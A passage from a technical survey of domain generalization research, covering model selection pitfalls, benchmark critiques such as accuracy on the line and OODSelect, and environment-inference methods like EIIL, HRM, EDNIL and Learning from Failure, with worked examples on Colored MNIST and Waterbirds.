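Test accuracy therefore falls by 6.5 points for each point gained on validation, so choosing among 20 networks by validation accuracy selects the one that relies most on colour. A larger validation set would only make that network more likely to be chosen.

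IRM's search did produce networks that largely ignored colour, since test-domain validation selected one with 65.2% accuracy, but training-domain validation rejected them. Most of DomainBed's algorithms can also behave like ERM under some hyperparameters, such as a penalty weight near zero, and training-domain validation will favour those hyperparameters on data like these.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation does not solve the problem. When the reversed environment is hidden, colour predicts the label in the same way in the other two, so a network trained on either does well on the other by using colour. When the environment with 80% agreement is hidden, colour and label are correlated in opposite directions in the remaining two. A network that learns colour in one scores about 10% in the other, while a network that learns nothing scores 50%. Cross-validation then tends to select hyperparameters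 that prevent learning, which probably explains why ERM scored 46.6% and IRM 49.5% in that experiment.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without a rule for model selection. Both the algorithm and the rule depend on an assumption about how the test environment differs from the training environments. Krueger and colleagues suggested choosing hyperparameters on a different dataset that has several environments, but this works only if the two datasets are similar enough. If the validation data have group annotations, one can instead select models by worst-group accuracy, which is zero for a model that always follows colour.

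Model selection does not explain all of IRM's results. With test-domain validation, IRM averaged about 69% accuracy on the six datasets other than Colored MNIST, and ERM averaged about 71%. More than half of that gap comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 36.0% and ERM 41.6%. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) object that standard evaluations do not show which factors cause such failures, and they propose a way to divide an algorithm's error into components.

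### WILDS, ERM++ and pretrained networks

WILDS is a 2021 collection of datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. In one, models are trained on tissue samples from several hospitals and tested on samples from a new hospital. In another, they are trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites the WILDS paper, along with DomainBed and Yang and colleagues' study, as evidence that no domain generalization method consistently beats ERM.

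The ERM baseline also improved. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) keeps the plain average loss and tunes other parts of training. It uses validation data to decide how long to train, then retrains on the training and validation data together. It also starts from better pretrained weights, trains the new final layer before the rest of the network, and averages the network's weights over the course of training. The table gives average accuracies on DomainBed's five non-MNIST datasets with a ResNet-50. SWAD is an earlier weight-averaging method.

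| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2% |
| CORAL | 64.5% |
| ERM with SWAD | 66.9% |
| CORAL with SWAD | 67.3% |
| ERM++ | 68.9% |

Weight averaging added almost three points to either method, while CORAL's use of environment labels added 0.3 or 0.4 points. ERM++ beat all the earlier methods it was compared with, although some of its advantage comes from starting with better weights than they had.

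Pretraining had a larger effect with a vision transformer, a newer type of network. ERM averaged 61.1%, and ERM++, which started from the weights of the large pretrained model DINOv2, averaged 78.6%. On Terra Incognita, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 67.4%. ERM++ also matched a method that uses a large text encoder and a method that updates the network on test data.

Such gains may be weak evidence that a method can identify an invariant feature by comparing environments. Teterwak and colleagues point out that the pretraining data may resemble the test environment more than the training environments do. For example, a network might be pretrained on photographs, trained on sketches from DomainBed, and tested on photographs. It could then do well mainly by retaining what it learned in pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) treats this as a leak of information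 about the test data. PACS and VLCS are too small to train a network from scratch, so the paper recommends starting from self-supervised weights, which come from pretraining without human labels. It also recommends testing each trained model in several environments, which makes it harder to tune a model to one of them.

### Do the benchmarks contain a correlation that reverses?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) note in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that benchmark results have challenged the promise that causal modelling leads to robust generalization. The main defence of invariance methods is that most of these benchmarks don't test what the methods are designed for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves observed that only one of their seven datasets, Colored MNIST, changes the relation between image and label. In the other six, the environment changes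 how the images look but probably not how they relate to the label.

*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar distinction made by Ye and colleagues in 2022. In a correlation shift, the spurious feature takes the same values as before but relates differently to the label, as colour does in Colored MNIST. In a diversity shift, the feature takes new values, as when a model trained on cartoons has to classify sketches. Ye and colleagues found that algorithms that do well under one kind of shift tend to do poorly under the other. IRM helps with correlation shifts, so averaging results over datasets with mostly diversity shifts would hide its advantage.

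Even a correlation shift may be too weak to favour the invariant model, because following colour does harm only where colour predicts the label less well than shape does. If colour agrees with c per cent of the test labels in Colored MNIST, the model that follows colour in a fraction q of conflicts has a test accuracy of

75 + (c − 75)q

ERM would therefore score higher than a perfect invariant model on a benchmark with c = 78, even though colour is less correlated with the label there than in either training environment.

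The formula also gives a way to check real benchmarks. Validation accuracy rises with q, so models with higher validation accuracy have higher test accuracy if c is above 75 and lower test accuracy if c is below 75. Researchers can therefore train many models on a dataset and see which pattern appears, without knowing what the spurious feature is.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) collected the measurements needed for such a check in *Accuracy on the Line*, a study of a broader question. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on new data from the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted test set. Both axes used the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

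On many datasets the points lay close to a rising straight line. R², which measures the fit and is 1 for a perfect line, was 0.996 for a new version of the ImageNet test set and 0.984 for the WILDS satellite images. For the WILDS camera-trap images, it was 0.881 for pretrained networks and 0.536 for those trained from scratch. In further tests on several of the datasets, changing the hyperparameters, training length or amount of data moved models along the line and rarely off it.

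The hospital tissue dataset from WILDS was an exception. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at the new hospital, so accuracy on familiar data poorly predicted accuracy elsewhere.

Some researchers conclude from the rising lines that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, so improving accuracy in the old environments is usually the best way to prepare for a new one. That would justify ERM. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude instead that the benchmarks are flawed. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. A related workshop paper from the group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets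 as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, which is that the spurious correlation must reverse or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

The team then examined leading datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, and found accuracy on the line in most of them. It calls these datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example of what these datasets miss, from a study of X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis to treat the condition. A model that relies on the tube can do well on such data but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

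This argument weakens the case against invariance methods, but it does not show that they work. A rising line implies that the test set did not require a model to discard its spurious features, so it does not show how IRM would perform on a test set that did. The argument also does not establish how often real shifts are of the harmful kind. The satellite and camera-trap shifts are real, and both produced rising lines.

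### Harmful subsets inside the benchmarks

In their paper on aggregation, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for harmful shifts inside existing test sets. Models that are more accurate on the training distribution might do better on a test set overall but worse on some of its examples. Their method, OODSelect, trains between 710 and 4,200 varied models per dataset and records which test examples each classifies correctly. It then searches for a subset of a chosen size on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy on the training distribution. It uses separate models for the search and the final measurement.

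On Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 for the whole test set and −0.77 for a subset of 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. That subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the rest looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 for a subset containing 77% of the images. Models that were more accurate overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs.

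The next table lists the largest subset the team found on each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Test examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (WILDS) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue samples, hospital 5 (WILDS) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue samples, hospital 4 (WILDS) | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
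| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

OODSelect searches for negative correlations, so finding some is not surprising in itself. The separate models guard against patterns peculiar to the models used in the search. Wrong labels could also cause negative correlations, since a better model will disagree with a wrong label more often. The team argues against this explanation by noting that the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full test set.

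The sizes of the subsets suggest that harmful correlations are common in some benchmarks and rare in others, such as PACS. But a negative correlation does not show which feature is responsible, and the experiment did not test whether IRM or a similar method would do better than ERM on these subsets.

### Tests that contain a reversal

Testing the defence directly requires a dataset whose spurious correlation is known to reverse. *Spawrious* (2023) provides six such tasks, with 152,064 artificially generated images in total. In each task, a model must recognize a dog's breed, and the spurious feature is the background. There are two types of task, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version. In the "one-to-one" type, each breed has its own usual background, which changes at test time. In the "many-to-many" type, a group of breeds shares a group of backgrounds, and two such groups exchange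 backgrounds at test time.

*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) compared environment-based methods on two of these tasks and on Colored MNIST, using a pretrained ResNet-50. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Spawrious, one-to-one easy | Spawrious, many-to-many hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 33.0% / 25.1% | 91.0% / 84.1% | 77.4% / 54.9% |
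| IRM | 65.1% / 64.6% | 93.0% / 86.2% | 64.7% / 35.2% |
| CORAL | 63.6% / 59.2% | 93.1% / 86.4% | 76.7% / 53.7% |
| DANN | 67.3% / 66.4% | 94.0% / 87.6% | 76.8% / 55.4% |

On Colored MNIST, all three environment-based methods in the table roughly doubled ERM's average accuracy, as the defence predicts. On the easy Spawrious task, they beat ERM by two or three points, not much more than the variation between runs. On the hard task, IRM was 13 points below ERM in average accuracy and 20 points below in worst-group accuracy, while CORAL and DANN were about equal to ERM.

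A correlation that reverses at test time is therefore not enough to give IRM an advantage, because an invariance method can remove a correlation only if it also differs between the training environments. Even then, IRM can fail in the ways that Rosenfeld and colleagues and Kamath and colleagues describe. The comparison also somewhat favours the environment-based methods. Medina and colleagues chose when to stop training using the mean of average and worst-group accuracy, which requires group annotations. They also sampled the environments equally for these methods but at random for ERM, so the penalties may not account for the whole difference on Colored MNIST.

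The training data can matter as much as the method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When the correlation between color and label had the same direction there as in the two usual training environments, the methods still did far worse in the reversed environment than in the others. Most of that gap disappeared when the added environment was also reversed.

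Some methods also use unlabelled examples from the test environment. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested several of these on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST with very few such examples. Most helped little, and some did worse than ERM. One reason is that methods such as DANN match input distributions without regard to the labels, so they may align backgrounds or colours instead of the features that determine the label. However, DANN was the best of the four methods on Colored MNIST in Medina and colleagues' comparison, so its success depends strongly on the setting.

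Even benchmarks built around spurious correlations often disagree in this way. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another, and that some benchmarks do not measure a method's performance meaningfully. They advise practitioners to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

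## Searching for the partition that most violates invariance, 2020 to 2023

IRM and group DRO need training data partitioned into groups across which the spurious correlation differs, and most datasets come without such a partition. In 2020 and 2021, Creager and colleagues developed an algorithm to find one, called Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL). Creager (2023) explains in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* that because standard training tends to learn spurious features, a model trained that way can help find the partition that exposes them.

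### How EIIL infers environments

IRMv1 takes the environments as given and looks for a model with a small penalty. EIIL begins with the reverse problem. It takes a model as given and looks for the environments in which that model's penalty is largest. The whole method has four steps:

1. Train a reference model f, usually by ERM on the pooled data, and freeze it.
2. Give each example i a number q_i between 0 and 1, the probability that it belongs to environment 1 rather than environment 2. Start from random values and adjust them by gradient steps until the penalty stops growing.
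3. Assign each example to one environment at random, using its probability.
4. Train a new model from scratch on these environments, with IRM, group DRO or a similar method.

The objective in step 2 is the IRMv1 penalty with probabilities in place of fixed memberships:

R_1(w) = (1/N) Σ q_i · ℓ(w·f(x_i), y_i)

R_2(w) = (1/N) Σ (1 − q_i) · ℓ(w·f(x_i), y_i)

maximize over q: |dR_1/dw| + |dR_2/dw| at w = 1

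N is the number of training examples.

With two classes and the cross-entropy loss, one can find the maximum without a search. An example with margin m contributes −m / (1 + e^m) to its environment's derivative. This is negative if the reference model classifies the example correctly and positive if it does not. Contributions with opposite signs cancel within an environment, so the objective is largest when one environment contains all the examples the reference model classifies correctly and the other contains the rest. Just Train Twice, published at about the same time, begins with the same division.

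The formula also implies that the search must fail if the reference model classifies every training example correctly, because all the contributions then have the same sign and every assignment gives the same total. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model for Waterbirds had reached 100% training accuracy by the end of training.

### The best split of Colored MNIST

Creager and colleagues measure how informative a division is by its group sufficiency gap:

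Δ = E | E[y | S(x), e_1] − E[y | S(x), e_2] |

S(x) is the model's output, and each label is 0 or 1. The gap is the average difference between the two environments' mean labels for examples with the same output. It is 0 for a model that satisfies IRM's constraint and can be at most 1.

Their Proposition 1 concerns a binary spurious feature z. If the environments are defined by whether z agrees with the label, a model that uses only z has the largest possible gap. Conversely, if the reference model uses only z, no other division gives it a larger gap. The proof is that examples with z = 1 always have label 1 in the environment where z and the label agree, and always have label 0 in the other. The labels are reversed for examples with z = 0, so the difference between environments is 1 for every example.

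For Colored MNIST, the proposition's reference model uses only colour. Its best outputs on the pooled images are +1.73 and −1.73, the log-odds for an accuracy of 85%. Each image it gets right contributes −0.15 × 1.73 ≈ −0.26 to the derivative, and each one it gets wrong contributes 0.85 × 1.73 ≈ 1.47. The table compares four ways to divide the images.

| Division | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label | EIIL objective | Sufficiency gap |
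|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made environments | 90% and 80% | 75% and 75% | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| By whether colour matches the label | 100% and 0% | 75% and 75% | 0.44 | 1 |
| By the label itself | 85% and 85% | 75% and 75% | 0 | 1 |
| At random | 85% and 85% | 75% and 75% | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the images by whether colour matches the label puts 85% in one environment, where colour is always right, and 15% in the other, where it is always wrong. This gap of 100 percentage points is ten times the gap between the environments Arjovsky and colleagues made by hand, where colour is right for 90% and 80% of the images. Shape is right for 75% of the images in both new environments, because colour and shape err independently. Comparing the new environments therefore gives an invariant learner much stronger evidence for discarding colour than comparing the original ones.

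Dividing the Waterbirds dataset by whether the bird has its usual background would work the same way, and waterbirds would make up 23% of each environment.

### The binning shortcut and its flaw

Using gradient steps to optimize a separate probability for each example becomes slow on large datasets, so Creager and colleagues also derived a shortcut. It sorts the examples into bins by the reference model's output, so that examples in the same bin have nearly the same prediction. Within each bin, it places the examples labelled 1 in one environment and those labelled 0 in the other, so the two environments' mean labels differ by 1, the largest difference possible.

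The flaw is that the gap in a bin does not depend on which environment receives the positive examples. A colour-only model on Colored MNIST fills just two bins, red and green. Putting the red images labelled 1 and the green images labelled 0 in the same environment divides the data by colour match. Putting all the images labelled 1 in the same environment divides the data by label, as in the third row of the table. Both divisions have a gap of 1, but only the first isolates colour. When the data is divided by label, a picture of a 7 has label 1 in one environment and label 0 in the other, so shape looks just as unstable as colour.

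Creager and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum is not unique. They also prove that dividing the data by label maximizes the IRMv1 penalty, but their proof computes the penalty separately in each bin. The original penalty adds up the derivatives of all the examples first, and these cancel when the data are divided by label, which explains the zero in the table. When the team used the shortcut in experiments, they divided the data according to the reference model's mistakes. This isolates colour if the model uses only colour, but it divides the data by label if the model gives every example the same label, as happened in one experiment.

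*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) gives two conditions that inferred groups must meet. "Falsity exposure" requires every spurious correlation to vary between the groups, because an invariant learner may keep one that stays the same. "Label balance" requires the groups to contain the same proportion of each label. Dividing the data by label is an extreme violation of this condition. The paper shows that existing methods can violate both conditions.

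### Results on four datasets

Creager and colleagues used IRM in the last step for Colored MNIST and Adult-Confounded, and group DRO for the other two datasets. The last column of the table gives the same learner's result when trained with environment or group labels, which EIIL does not use.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
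| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |
| Adult-Confounded, test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | not tested |

On Colored MNIST, EIIL discarded the environment labels and used an ordinary ERM network as the reference model. It did slightly better than IRM with the hand-made environments, as the larger gap would suggest. Replacing the ERM network with a hand-coded colour classifier did not help (68.0%), so ERM was already biased enough. Splitting the images by the reference model's mistakes worked as well as the gradient search (69.0%). All of these runs used IRM's published settings, which had been chosen with help from the test environment.

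On Waterbirds, EIIL closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO, and average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. The choice of reference model was critical, and the team trained it for a single pass through the data because longer training gave worse results. This fits the evidence that networks learn backgrounds early and memorize exceptions late. After one pass, waterbirds on land are still among the model's mistakes. The settings for group DRO came from Sagawa and colleagues, who had chosen them using validation data with group annotations.

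The result on CivilComments is weaker evidence than it seems. The task is to recognize toxic online comments, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. The team divided the 269,038 training comments by whether the reference model classified them correctly, and chose that model's settings by the final worst-group accuracy on validation data. This selected a constant classifier, which gives every comment the same label, so its mistakes were all the comments with the other label. EIIL had therefore divided the data by label, and the gain of 5.4 points came from running group DRO on the two classes, without any information about identities.

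Adult-Confounded is a resampled version of 1994 US census records, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In the training data, 94% of men and 6% of women have the high-income label, regardless of race. The test data reverse these proportions, so a model that used only sex would be 94% accurate in training and 6% accurate on the test. The team tried 20 random settings for each method and kept the one with the best test accuracy, which makes all the results optimistic.

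An ablation on the same data shows which parts of EIIL matter.

| Version | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 68.7% | 79.8% |
| Inferred environments without the IRMv1 penalty | 78.6% | 69.2% |
| IRM with random environments | 94.7% | 17.6% |

Most of the improvement over ERM came without any invariance penalty. IRM averages the loss within each environment before adding the averages together, so an example in a small environment counts for more than one in a large environment. For the ideal division of Colored MNIST, each image in the smaller environment would count 5.7 times as much as one in the larger. Colour would then predict the label correctly for exactly half of the reweighted data, so using it would not lower the loss even under ERM. On Adult-Confounded, the penalty added a further ten points.

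The sufficiency gap comes from research on algorithmic fairness, in which the environments are demographic groups. A score satisfies group sufficiency if people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. For example, if 70% of men with a certain credit score repay their loans, 70% of women with that score should too. Creager and colleagues point out that the IRMv1 penalty reduces the violation of this condition when a model has a single output. They took the idea of searching for the worst division from fairness methods designed for data without recorded race or sex.

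On Adult-Confounded, EIIL came closer to group sufficiency across the four combinations of race and sex than Adversarially Reweighted Learning, a fairness method that scored 61.3% on the test. Some differences between the groups remained. "Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" also warns that a prediction task can be unfair because of what the model has to predict, and that repartitioning the data may not fix this.

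### When the reference model already uses the right feature

EIIL treats whatever the reference model relies on as spurious. Creager and colleagues tested this dependence on the reference model by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST. The label noise, which is 25% in the original dataset, determines how reliably a digit's shape predicts its label.

With more than 20% noise, EIIL matched or beat IRM trained on the hand-made environments. Between 10% and 20%, it was worse than IRM but still better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed. EIIL did well at every noise level when the hand-coded colour classifier replaced the reference model.

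With 5% label noise, for example, shape agrees with 95% of labels, so ERM learns shape. EIIL then divides the images by this model's mistakes, which separates them by whether shape agrees with the label and makes shape look spurious. IRM therefore favours colour, which is right for only 10% of the test images, so EIIL ends with a much worse model than the one it started from.

A regression experiment gave the same result for reference models that use a mixture of features. The data came from a version of Arjovsky and colleagues' example with a cause and an effect of the target. The hand-built reference models ranged from using only the cause to using only the effect, and EIIL beat IRM only when the reference model relied mostly on the effect.

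Someone who uses EIIL must therefore know in advance that ERM has learned the wrong feature. Creager and colleagues suggest checking this on validation data with a shift similar to the one expected in use, and choosing a reference model that is much less accurate on that data than on the training data. But such validation data would already reveal a lot about the spurious feature.

### Making the reference model more biased

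Mishra and Liu (2022), in *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to improve a reference model that relies on a mixture of features. They run environment inference once, train a new ERM model on the larger of the two environments, and use it as the reference for the next round. After about nine rounds, they train with IRM on the final partition.

Colored MNIST shows why repetition can help. Suppose the reference model follows colour in 80% of the images where colour and shape conflict, and shape in the other 20%. Among the images it classifies correctly, colour agrees with the label in 97% and shape in 80%. Colour's lead has grown from 10 points in the pooled data to 18, so a model trained on these images will probably rely on colour even more. If the reference model instead starts with the wrong preference and follows shape in 80% of conflicts, repetition works against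 the method. Among the images it classifies correctly, shape then agrees with the label in 94% and colour in 88%, so the next reference model will favour shape.

The method therefore assumes that the spurious feature carries more information about the label than the invariant one. Mishra and Liu conjecture that each round then increases the difference, and they support this with measurements. Over the rounds, the reference model's accuracy on the smaller environment fell, and the share of images there without the usual spurious correlation rose.

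One test of the method used handwritten digits pasted over photographs, with one usual photograph for each digit. In the version where about 98.5% of the training images had their usual background, the two original environments differed very little, with unusual backgrounds in 1% and 2% of images. IRM with those environment labels did worse than ERM. Repeated inference did best, well ahead of EIIL. On Colored MNIST, where the first reference model is already close to a pure colour classifier, repeated inference improved accuracy only slightly but made the results more stable.

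In another version, 10% of the images in one environment and 20% in the other had unusual backgrounds. ERM then did best. Repeated inference still beat EIIL but did worse than IRM, because the first reference model relied too little on the background.

FEED, another method, changes how the reference model learns. It uses a generalized cross-entropy loss, which for an example whose correct label has probability p under the model is

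(1 − p^q) / q

with q between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is p^q times that of ordinary cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, an example the model already gets right with 90% confidence keeps 93% of its usual influence, while one whose correct label has a probability of only 10% keeps 20%. The model therefore strengthens whatever it learned first and pays little attention to exceptions.

FEED also keeps the exceptions out of the reference model's training data. It first trains the reference model for one pass on a random half of the data. It then reassigns every example according to whether the model or its exact opposite predicts the label better, and repeats. The half used for training gradually fills with examples that fit the spurious correlation.

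When shape is the more reliable feature in Colored MNIST, FEED still divides the images by colour, but EIIL does not. FEED assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn, whereas EIIL assumes that it is more predictive. A user who wants the model to recognize an easy feature would get the wrong partition from FEED. *ZIN* treats this ambiguity formally.

Strongly biased references can also cause overcorrection. Creager and colleagues tested a method that trains a biased model with the same loss at q = 0.7 and gives more weight to the examples on which that model does badly. On Colored MNIST, the resulting model learned to predict the opposite of what colour indicates in training, so its accuracy was only 15.0% in training but 90.0% in the test environment, far above the 75% achievable from shape alone.

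### Learning the partition and the predictor together

EIIL infers the environments once and never revises them. Creager and colleagues tried alternating between updating the model and updating the environments, but found no benefit. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, explain why this alternation can fail. As the model becomes more invariant, it discards the features that distinguish the environments, and the next round cannot infer the environments without them.

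Their earlier method, which Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (HRM), avoids this by inferring environments from the features that the invariant model has rejected. It alternates between two parts:

1. Clustering fits several prediction rules to the data, each with its own parameters, and assigns each example to the rule that predicts its label best.
2. The invariant learner treats the clusters as environments. It multiplies each input variable by a learned number between 0 and 1 and penalizes differences between the environments' gradients, which drives the numbers for unstable variables towards 0.

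The next round of clustering uses only the variables that the learner has set aside. On Colored MNIST, two rules based on colour would be "red means 1" and "red means 0", and assigning each image to the rule that fits it would recover the division by whether colour matches the label. The first round is riskier because it uses all the variables, so the rules could just as easily differ in how they relate shape to the label. The team proves that leaving out the invariant features moves the clusters further apart, under an assumption about how the information in the features varies across environments.

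An example in the paper shows why even labelled environments may need to be divided further. Each photograph shows a cat or a dog, on grass or in water, and is signed by either Irma or Eric, the two photographers. In both training environments, 90% of cats are in water and 90% of dogs are on grass. Irma signed 90% of the cat pictures in one environment and 10% in the other. Comparing the environments shows that the signature is unreliable, but the background looks invariant. Dividing each environment again by whether the animal has its usual background shows that the background is unreliable too.

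The team compared the methods on simulated data with ten input variables, one of them spurious. Of the 2,000 training examples, 95% came from an environment with a strong positive correlation between that variable and the target, and 5% came from one with a weaker negative correlation. The ten test environments had correlations ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

| Method | Average error | Error in the worst environment |
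|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.510 | 0.608 |
| EIIL | 0.507 | 0.613 |
| IRM with environment labels | 0.456 | 0.472 |
| HRM, one round | 0.488 | 0.577 |
| HRM | 0.449 | 0.465 |

EIIL did no better than ERM, and HRM matched IRM only with its feedback loop. In a second simulation, where the spurious variable was an effect of the target, EIIL did much worse than ERM. Its error rose from 0.075 in the first training environment to 1.884 in the most distant test environment, while ERM's rose from 0.290 to 0.689 and HRM's stayed at about 0.32. EIIL's very low training error suggests that it kept the effect and discarded causes of the target, as in the label-noise experiment. On three real datasets, covering car insurance, income and house prices, HRM had the lowest error in 16 of 18 test environments.

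HRM works only if each input variable is either invariant or spurious, so it cannot handle images, in which every pixel may carry both kinds of information. The kernelized version replaces the input variables with neural tangent features, which describe how a small change to each of the network's weights would change its output for a given example. Training a very wide network is approximately a linear regression on these features. The method finds the direction in the space of these features that predicts the label invariantly, removes it, and clusters the examples by what remains.

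This extension needs so much computation that Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, ran it on only 5,000 of the 50,000 Colored MNIST images. Its accuracy was also unstable, averaging 58.0% in the reversed environment with a standard deviation of 11.5 points between runs.

### EDNIL

Huang and colleagues' own method, EDNIL, replaces the clusters with a neural network that has one output head for each environment. All the heads share the same features, and each learns its own rule for predicting the label. The probability that an example belongs to environment e depends on how well head e predicts its label:

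P(e | x, y) = exp(−ℓ_e / τ) / Σ_e′ exp(−ℓ_e′ / τ)

Here ℓ_e is the loss of head e on the example, and τ controls how sharp the assignment is. If two heads have losses of 0.2 and 2.0, and τ = 0.5, the example belongs to the first environment with 97% probability.

Three loss terms shape the environments. One increases the differences between the heads' rules. Another keeps the environments independent of the label, which rules out dividing the data by label. The third penalizes differences between environments in the average loss of the current invariant model, which EDNIL trains with IRM at the same time. This keeps features the model has already found to be invariant from being treated as spurious.

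The label term proved essential on a version of Adult-Confounded. Without it, the environments depended only on the label, and accuracy on the reversed test data fell from 77.5% to 41.3%, about the same as ERM. Removing the feedback from the invariant model lowered accuracy to 72.5%. But the label term also limits where the method applies, since real environments can differ in their labels, as when hospitals have different rates of pneumonia.

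The next table gives accuracy on the hardest part of each test set. For IRM, the team supplied an ideal partition based on knowledge of the spurious feature. SNLI is a set of sentence pairs similar to MultiNLI, and its hardest part contains the pairs that a model confidently misclassifies when given only the second sentence.

| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | EDNIL | IRM, ideal division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
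| Adult-Confounded | 40.7% | 70.2% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Colored MNIST, 20% label noise | 21.7% | 63.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 72.8% | 68.6% | 78.6% | 83.2% |
| SNLI | 52.6% | 51.7% | 54.5% | 56.9% |

EDNIL matched the ideal partition on Colored MNIST and came close on Adult-Confounded, two datasets with simple spurious features. Its gains over ERM were smaller on Waterbirds (5.8 points, with a standard deviation of 4.3 between runs) and SNLI (1.9 points). Even the ideal partition raised accuracy on SNLI by only 4.3 points, so the partition was not the only thing limiting accuracy there.

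On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues had reported that EIIL gained 18 points over ERM, but Huang and colleagues found it 4 points below ERM. The two experiments used different networks and model selection methods. Huang and colleagues chose all settings on validation data with the same skew as the training data, as someone without group annotations would have to.

Such validation data can favour the wrong reference model. EIIL's validation accuracy was 95.8% with a reference model trained for 500 steps and 94.7% with one trained for 100 steps, but the 500-step model led to much worse results on waterbirds on land. EDNIL also starts from an ERM model, but its results changed little with how long that model was trained. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (2023) also found earlier methods sensitive to the number of training steps on Waterbirds. Its own method, combined with group DRO, reached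 a worst-group accuracy of 87% on that dataset.

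## Splitting the data by a classifier's mistakes, 2020 to 2022

With two classes, EIIL's search ends up separating the examples the reference model classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. Several other methods also start from a model's failures but use reweighting or group DRO instead of IRM. Learning from Failure, GEORGE and Just Train Twice need only one dataset. Predict then Interpolate needs data from at least two environments, and TOFU needs a related task with at least two.

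### Weighting the examples a biased network finds hard

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) used a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits and ten colours, in which 99% of the training images show a digit in its usual colour. A network trained to name the digit was only 50.3% accurate on test images where colour and digit were unrelated. A network trained to name the colour from equally skewed data was 99.97% accurate. Since both tasks had the same correlation, the team concluded that it does harm only when the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one. The training loss fell quickly to almost zero on images with the usual colours, but on the exceptions it rose at first and fell later.

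Their method trains two networks side by side. The biased network uses the generalized cross-entropy loss, the same loss that FEED uses, so it strengthens whatever it learns first. The other network uses ordinary cross-entropy, but each example has the weight

W = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D)

where ℓ_B is the biased network's loss on the example and ℓ_D is the other network's. If the biased network has a loss of 3 and the other a loss of 0.5, the weight is 0.86. If the biased network's loss is only 0.1, the weight is 0.17. The weights change throughout training, so the method never fixes a partition.

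When 99.5% of the training images had their usual colour, the method reached 63.4% accuracy on the balanced test images, compared with 35.3% for ERM and 59.7% for Group DRO, which used colour labels. The special loss was essential. With 99% usual colours, the method reached 74.0%, but only 49.9% when the biased network used ordinary cross-entropy, no better than ERM. A network trained with cross-entropy also partly learns the digits, so its loss doesn't reliably show which images are exceptions.

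### Clustering what a model has learned

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, look for groups in a model's features instead of its mistakes. Their method, GEORGE, has three steps:

1. Train a model by ERM.
2. Take the outputs of its second-to-last layer, compress them to fewer dimensions, and cluster the examples of each class separately. A score for how well the clusters separate determines their number.
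3. Train a new model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

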